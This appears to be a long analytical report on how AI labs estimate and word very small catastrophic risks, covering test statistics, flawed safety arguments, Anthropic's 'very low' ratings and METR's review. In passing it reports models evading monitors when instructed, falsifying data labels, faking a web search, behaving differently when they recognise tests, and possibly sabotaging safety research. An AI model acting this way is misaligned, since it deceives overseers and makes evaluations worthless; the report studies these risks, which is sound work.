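The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released in September, describes a test in which the model redid part of each of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff's records. An automated monitor flagged none of the results at the highest severity level, which covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the chance of such a flag is below about 1 in 18,000 per task.

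But a monitor can miss things, and OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. If the monitor caught only half of such behaviour, the upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs would double to about 1 in 9,000.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five freely available models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

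Testers learn little about other requests by repeating a few requests many times. Suppose users make many equally common kinds of request, and 1 kind in 1,000 always triggers a dangerous failure. A tester who picks 100 kinds at random and tries each 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of missing all the dangerous ones. In that case, the tester would have a million trials without a failure and, by the rule of three, an upper bound of about 1 in 330,000, although the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. The tester should instead count each kind as one trial, which makes 100 trials and gives a bound of 3%.

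A small difference between the test and real use can matter just as much. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. In the baseline runs, it falsified labels 17 times in 10,000, or about 1 in 590. Someone who had tested only the prompt with the explanation would have set an upper bound about 11 times lower than the baseline rate.

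OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by having a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some were much worse. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a forecast for GPT-5.4 that was 21 times too low. The forecast was that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual figure was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real software.

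The method also needs a lot of data to find rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 messages, they could rule out only behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of 1 in 230,000.

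Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which they usually can. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 98.9–100% of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' reasoning about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and others in which it made a model refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), another study found that the direction of the effect varied between models.

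Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long the model could reason. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. If a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other half count, so the upper bound doubles. If it recognises all of them, even three million tests without misbehaviour may provide no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

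Angell and colleagues can estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, which is too few to estimate such small chances by simple counting. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

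*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. The method has worked for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test, so a test of 1,000 requests might support a forecast for a million, but deployed models handle billions of requests a day.

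Both methods require someone to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, and they can't correct for a test that uses the wrong requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which uses another method to estimate the probability of rare behaviour, found that its estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, but finding one doesn't show how probable it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes.

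### When the safety argument may be wrong

Nobody can run three million trials of a possible catastrophe, so very small estimates usually come from an argument about why it won't happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate holds only if the argument is sound. They write the full probability as:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

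Here X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only one of these numbers that a safety report normally gives. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of the catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. Then:

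P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would barely change it. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. Experts can also calculate correctly from a bad model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their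 model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

A lab that calls a catastrophic risk "very low" also relies on an argument, often one based partly on test results. If the argument assumes that the model behaved in testing as it would in real use, P(not A) should include the chance that this assumption is false.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. In 1999, physicists studied whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more strange matter. They put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that stars would explode more often if those collisions were dangerous.

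The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Most errors wouldn't mean that the Earth was in danger, but the stated figure didn't account for the possibility of error.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the wider cosmic-ray argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however unlikely its survival was. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, an even lower bound than the old one. The case is therefore good evidence that P(not A) is not tiny, but it is no evidence that P(X|not A) is large.

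For the newer Large Hadron Collider, the main worry was that it would create a black hole. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if there were only a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. They concluded that the collider's safety report shouldn't be treated as conclusive, not that the collider was dangerous.

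They praised part of that report for using several arguments in sequence. The first was that black holes would quickly evaporate. If black holes didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth or stars. If that argument failed too, the survival of very dense stars showed that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

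Several independent arguments can support a much smaller probability than one can. If two such arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the earlier example falls to one in a billion. But arguments about AI may share an assumption, such as that the model isn't hiding its abilities, and if that assumption is wrong, they could all fail.

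### Choosing the last two numbers

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but P(not A) and P(X|not A) are hard to choose, as the table shows for a report that gives a probability of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
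| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 900 million |

So two readers of the same report could reach answers that differ by a factor of about 90,000. Retraction rates for biomedical papers offer some guidance on P(not A), although those papers are not much like safety reports. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A). One reasonable choice is the probability the reader would have given X before seeing the argument, since a failed argument gives no reason to change it. But for AI, people also disagree widely about that probability.

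When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument could in principle lower that estimate, but Ord and colleagues point out that almost any other value is higher. They also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. That answer works only for actions with no plausible way of causing a disaster, so it gives little reassurance about a powerful AI system.

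The formula also applies to the paper it comes from, which might contain a mistake. Even if there were a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

### How small risks add up

Like the aircraft failures described earlier, a harm that is very improbable in any one use can become likely over many. If each conversation with an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, a billion conversations will cause about 1,000 cases on average. The chance of at least one case in *n* uses is:

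1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues describe a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That averages one harmful answer a day, but the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one on any given day, because some days have several and others have none.

Small risks add up over time. A 0.1% chance of a disaster each year becomes a 4.9% chance over 50 years, close to the 5% you get by adding the annual chances. Adding is less accurate for larger risks, because a 1% annual chance becomes about 40% over 50 years, while adding gives 50%.

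In practice, the chance of harm differs from one request to the next. Jones and colleagues therefore multiply each request's chance of passing safely and subtract the product from 1. One very dangerous request can add more risk than all the others combined. If 999,999 requests each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, their combined risk is about 0.1%. Adding one request with a 50% chance raises the total to just over 50%.

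An average also doesn't show how the cases are distributed. An average of 1,000 cases in a billion conversations might mean separate accidents that happen at a steady rate. It might also mean a 1-in-1,000 chance that every copy of the model shares a flaw that causes a million cases, and no cases if the flaw is absent. A society could probably cope with the first much more easily than the second.

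A developer can start from the total risk it is willing to accept and work backwards. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 over a billion conversations, it would need to keep the chance per conversation below about one in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three trillion trials without a catastrophe.

### A small share of ChatGPT's users

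A small share of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency or heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave only percentages, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted into the numbers of people in the last column, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

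| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI described conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". That may be fair for a single conversation, but a reader who saw only those words probably wouldn't guess that more than a million people a week were involved. The percentage also depends on whether it counts messages or users. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, but among 0.07% of users.

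These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. The categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

False positives are another problem, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose only 0.02% of users actually showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would report 0.07%, and about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would be false positives. When a condition is rare, most of the people flagged can be false positives even at an error rate that would hardly matter for a common condition.

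The weekly figures can't be used to work out a yearly total either. The total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week.

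## What do AI labs mean by "very low" risk?

Anthropic started calling the risk of certain AI catastrophes "very low" in October 2025, but its published policy doesn't give a probability for the phrase. A company that meant 1 in 200 and one that meant 1 in 2 million could both use it. Anthropic's documents show which disasters the phrase covers, the evidence for it, and why the company stopped using it for one kind of risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade their models mainly by capability, so their labels aren't directly comparable.

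### Anthropic's ratings

The first rating appeared in a pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The summary described this risk as "very low, but not completely negligible", while the introduction omitted "completely". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote "not fully negligible" in the online announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. A risk that is "not completely negligible" could be almost negligible, whereas "not negligible" suggests that somebody should act on it. The difference may well be unintended, but readers have only these words from which to judge the exact level of risk.

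The summary also described several ways sabotage could happen as having "similar but low levels of absolute risk". If "low" meant a higher risk than "very low", the total risk would be smaller than its parts, which is impossible. The company therefore wasn't using the two terms as separate grades in 2025, though a change from one to the other made the news ten months later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under a new version of the company's safety policy. It rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe. The table shows these ratings alongside the earlier and later ones.

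| Published | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
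| April 2026 | Misalignment of Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

In the text just below its February ratings, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low" for each of its priority threats, although it had rated three of the four "very low". Here too, "low" seems to have meant simply "not high".

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April document on Mythos Preview, still describes the risk from a more capable model as "very low" but adds that it has risen. The phrase therefore covers a range of probabilities. If that range ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a thousandfold under the same label, and a reader who remembered only the label would think the risk had not changed.

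Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, as "very low". Three weeks later, the rating for misalignment was "low".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, again attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also said in the August report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

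The incidents were evidence about how reliable the safety argument was, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. More doubt about a safety argument can be a sound reason for a higher risk rating. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. After some surprising incidents, it decides that there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and that the chance of a catastrophe would then be 1 in 100. By the formula from the previous section, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 9,000, or 11 times the original figure, although the company has learned nothing new about the model's intentions.

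Anthropic's August rating for misalignment combined the level of risk and the company's uncertainty in one word, so someone who sees only "low" can't tell whether its best guess of the risk rose or its confidence fell. In February, Anthropic stated the two separately when it rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low", partly because of the arithmetic. Anthropic had divided the risk from misalignment into parts and called one of them, misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as with the pilot report, it can't be "very low". Anthropic could repair the argument by replying that it had used "low" loosely for that part, but it would then be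 conceding that "low" and "very low" aren't grades on a scale.

Mowshowitz also complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so "the conclusion is going to be kind of vibey". Mowshowitz thinks the risk is at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium", while still describing a near-term catastrophe as unlikely. Those two judgments are compatible, since "medium" on the British risk register covers chances of 1–5%, and most people would call a 3% chance unlikely. What Mowshowitz and Anthropic have published doesn't show whether they disagree about how dangerous the models are or have similar numbers in mind and use different words for them.

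### A corrected rating and a confusing one

In August, Anthropic also changed a published rating. According to Mowshowitz, the company reclassified the February risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low" instead of "very low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the change to an eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier.

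The February rating took account of those filters, so it depended on an assumption that turned out to be partly false. A reader who understood "very low but not negligible" exactly as Anthropic meant it could still have been falsely reassured. Readers can't tell from the correction how large the error was, because neither word has a number attached.

One known error among four ratings is too little evidence to estimate how often such ratings are wrong, but it is another reason to think that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flawed argument is optimistic. Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, since outsiders would have struggled to discover the gap.

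The rating for automated research is confusing for a different reason. It appears to rise from "very low" in the February table to "low" in August, but the same commentary reports that the rating "stays at" low, and Anthropic wrote in its September system card that it would "continue to assess" the risk as low.

The February report supports both descriptions. Its table said "very low", but in the main text Anthropic wrote that its evidence was enough to consider the risks from automated research "low for the time being". A journalist would therefore report a rise if they compared August with the February table, and no change if they compared it with the February text. Anthropic may have thought that the two February statements meant the same thing, but they no longer did once August's readers were watching for a move between "very low" and "low".

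### Which event, and by when?

A statement about catastrophic risk needs to specify an event and a period. Anthropic describes the events at some length. For instance, its rating for new kinds of weapons covers attacks that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and its rating for known kinds covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who use AI to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

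The event is harder to define for sabotage, because the sabotage need not be a catastrophe itself. An AI model might, for example, alter the results of safety research and so make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic's example of such an impact, in a footnote to the February report, is an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. How much this adds depends on what the likelihood would be without the sabotage. A 50% increase adds 1 in 2,000 to a chance of 1 in 1,000, but it adds five percentage points to a chance of 10%, which is 100 times as much.

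A "very low" risk of sabotage could mean that sabotage is very unlikely, that it would add little to the chance of disaster, or both. Readers who see "very low risk of catastrophe" probably think instead of the chance that the AI model kills a great many people.

None of the ratings in the table includes a time period. They describe the situation on a certain date, and Anthropic's policy requires a new report every three to six months, so a reader could take each rating to cover the time until the next report. But sabotage this year might contribute to a catastrophe many years later, so the rating could equally cover everything today's models will ever cause.

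The time period matters because small risks add up. If "very low" meant 1 in 1,000 for each six-month period, the risk over ten years would be about 2%, which is about 20 times higher than if it meant 1 in 1,000 for the whole decade. Labs also keep releasing new models, so a reader can't safely assume that the risk will stay the same from one report to the next.

### What "risk" means

The February report has separate headings for how bad each threat could be and how likely it is, but only one overall rating. Anthropic's other documents use the same words for quite different quantities. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, uses "very low" both for the chance that the model has dangerous, consistent goals of its own and for the risk that it will commit catastrophic sabotage. A model could have such goals and never get the opportunity to act on them, so the two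 quantities could differ by orders of magnitude.

In August, the company was more explicit. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic defined the risk from misalignment as the total expected harm that remains after its safeguards, and broke each part of it down as follows:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

This is the technical meaning of risk, and it improves clarity, but it also means that a rating no longer indicates a probability. If safeguards prevented the same share of the harm in both cases, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people would deserve the same rating as a 1-in-100 chance of killing 10,000, although the second event is 100 times as likely.

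The definition also makes "low" a surprisingly strong claim for the worst disasters. Under the limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the collider example, the risk of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would be "low" only if its probability were below 1 in 8 million. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant its ratings to meet such a standard, and the evidence it describes could hardly support one. The company presumably compares expected harm with something else, such as the harm it would expect from less careful development, but readers can't tell what from the word "low".

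Risk can also be marginal or absolute. In the February report, marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models, and absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose ten companies each had a model with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them caused a disaster would be about 1 in 1,000. But if a terrorist could get the same help from any of the ten models, the marginal risk of each might be close to zero, because the other nine would still be available if it were removed.

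A company could therefore call its own contribution to risk "very low" even if the industry as a whole were heading for disaster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, partly guards against this. It requires each Risk Report to assess the absolute risk left after the company's safeguards. It also commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other developers' models make the company's own contribution small.

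### Words where there could be numbers

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February report contains results from many tests, but its overall ratings are all in words.

The policy is much more exact about what a model can do. One threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In a footnote's example, if a year of ordinary progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold one. Another threshold is the ability to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy has no comparable figure for the boundary between "very low" and "low" risk.

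Anthropic has explained why it doesn't give a probability. In the pilot report, the company wrote that it didn't understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". In an August passage on automated research that Mowshowitz quotes, it said the probabilities were hard to assess and again reported no consensus on a specific likelihood.

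These are good reasons not to publish a figure such as 0.037%. A precise number can look like a measurement, and no one has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. They are weaker reasons for giving no figures at all. If one writer thinks the chance is 1 in 100 and another thinks it is 1 in 100,000, both can agree to "very low", just as Sherman Kent's colleagues could all agree to "serious possibility". Readers then don't learn that the writers disagree.

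The company also uses the ratings to make a decision that depends on how large the risk is. In February, it concluded that developing and releasing its models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths if its probability is 1 in 1,000, and 8,000 if it is 1 in a million. The benefits of an AI company might outweigh the second toll but not the first. Anyone who concludes that the benefits are greater must therefore have at least a rough idea of where the risk lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

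Anthropic may also worry that people would quote a number without its caveats. A headline such as "AI company admits 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe" would leave out the event, the period and the doubts, and could leave readers more alarmed than the company's own staff. This is speculation, but the worry would be reasonable. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation, because Mowshowitz found that the August report disclosed a good deal of unflattering information that the company did not have to reveal.

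### METR's review of one rating

The best outside check on a "very low" rating is METR's review of the February section on automated research. METR had access to unpublished material, including the questions in a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The survey was the main evidence for the rating, because Claude Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer rule much out.

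The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 49% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a million. METR objected that the answers were consistent with any level of risk from 0 to 50%.

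Earlier sections described surveys whose lowest possible answers were 1% or 5%. The lowest answer in this survey covered every probability below 50%, yet the company used the survey to support a claim of "very low" risk. Probabilities within that range could imply very different risks. Suppose a model able to replace an entry-level researcher would have a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. If the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace one were just under 50%, the risk by this route would be almost 1 in 200, but if the chance were under 1%, the risk would be below 1 in 10,000.

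METR recommended adding an option "closer to representing 'very low'", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff write any percentage. This is the closest either organisation came to putting a number on "very low". But the number is for the chance that a model has a certain ability, and a catastrophe would require several more things to go wrong, so it doesn't imply that METR would call a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe "very low".

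The survey's wording may also have pushed answers down. The introduction described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so staff who read it knew which answer their employer expected.

Five of the 16 people nevertheless chose something higher than "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Some had apparently been thinking of an easier threshold, and others became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one didn't answer.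 METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of them. It also noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result downwards.

A better answer scale wouldn't have solved every problem. Because of its earlier research on software developers, METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. The rule of three also doesn't apply to the survey, because 16 opinions about one model aren't 16 independent tests. Even if all the staff had answered "below 1%", they could have been wrong for the same reason.

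METR also questioned whether the survey asked about the right event. AI could do all the coding, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. It would not have replaced the researchers entirely, but progress might still accelerate enough to be dangerous. METR was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risks "low".

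METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". It relied mostly on evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. This lack of reports is stronger evidence than "no evidence of" often is, because people would probably notice if a widely available model had taken over a scientific field. It doesn't show that a more capable model would be safe, and METR excluded Claude Mythos Preview from its conclusion.

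METR's agreement shows that a rating can be reasonable even when the published argument for it is poor. It doesn't show that the two organisations meant the same probability, since METR gave no figure for the catastrophe either. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. It removed nothing, and a review this critical suggests that the veto had little effect, but METR wants the company to have only the power to redact future reviews.

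METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood in late April and another that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The corrections included one to the description of the survey result, so readers who see only the updated version may miss how Anthropic first presented it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main labels describe a model's abilities. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

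When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated one version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and therefore added safeguards. "High" described what the model might enable without those safeguards. A reader could easily mistake it for the risk that remained with them, which could have been small. OpenAI's standard was that the safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework doesn't define that phrase as a probability.

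The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level. Like "very low", "acceptable" has no published number. It also expresses a decision, since a person can accept a fairly large risk if the benefits seem large enough.

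An outside tester can check a capability label by finding out whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but no one can directly test Anthropic's rating that the chance of a catastrophe is "very low". However, Anthropic is trying to estimate how much danger is left after the precautions, which most people want to know and would have to work out for themselves from a capability label.

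### What the law requires

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's main AI safety law requires a company to state a catastrophic risk as a number. Companies can choose to sign the EU code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, in either figures or words. The code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" and a grid that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Unlike the one-word score, the grid shows whether a risk is small because the event is improbable or because it would do little damage.

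California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition gives numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its probability.

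California's legal definition of "catastrophic risk" also covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's ratings do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with the legal definition in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but might not count towards Anthropic's published rating. Smaller disasters tend to be more likely than larger ones, so a "very low" rating in a Risk Report doesn't mean that the risk under California's definition is just as low.

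SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could matter if a company published a figure that its own staff knew to be wrong. It would be much harder to apply to "very low", because a prosecutor would first have to establish what the company meant.

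## Which ways of stating tiny risks would mislead least?

A statement would probably mislead least if it named the event and the period, gave a range of numbers, and described the strength of the evidence in a separate sentence. Nobody has tested that combination on chances below 1 in 10,000, so the case for it rests mainly on the problems with the alternatives.

### Six candidates

A good statement of a tiny risk causes little false alarm or false reassurance, shows readers when the evidence is weak, and lets someone check the claim later. The table compares six candidates on these points. The entries on alarm and reassurance are judgments based on experiments that mostly used larger probabilities.

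| Way of stating the risk | How it could falsely alarm | How it could falsely reassure | Shows weak evidence? | Can anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | Most readers think of 2–20% | "Unlikely" draws attention to reasons for safety | No | No |
| Word with its number range | The word may raise estimates | Readers may take a definition for a finding | No | Roughly |
| One term for each factor of ten | Neighbouring terms sound alike | Neighbouring terms sound alike | Only with a "not known" category | Yes, given enough similar cases |
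| Upper bound with its evidence | Readers may take the limit for a best guess | The tests may not match real use | Yes | Yes, by checking the evidence |
| Comparison with a familiar risk | The comparison may be frightening in itself | It may hide a longer period or a worse outcome | No | Only if it includes a number |
| Separate confidence rating | "Low confidence" may sound ominous | "Low confidence" may sound like "improbable" | Yes | Partly |

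Words alone mislead most, although labs mostly use them for their overall ratings. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) found that regulators in fields such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power very seldom set safety limits in words, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low".

Printing a numerical range beside a probability word helps with larger chances, and METR suggested doing so in Anthropic's staff survey. For a chance of 1 in 100,000, the writer may do better to leave out the word, because readers will take it to mean a much higher chance.

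### One step for every factor of ten

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose a scale that replaces words with numbered levels, one for each order of magnitude. Level 8 covers chances above 1 in 10, level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to level 1, which covers 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Assessors combine the level with a grade for the severity of the harm.

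A logarithmic scale, whose levels each span the same factor, suits tiny chances much better than a linear scale, whose levels are equally wide. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example in which a linear scale would need 1,000 levels and a logarithmic one only four. But any set of levels loses information. If the borders are at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, chances of 1 in 900 and 1 in 1,100 fall in different levels despite being nearly equal, while 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 9,000 share a level.

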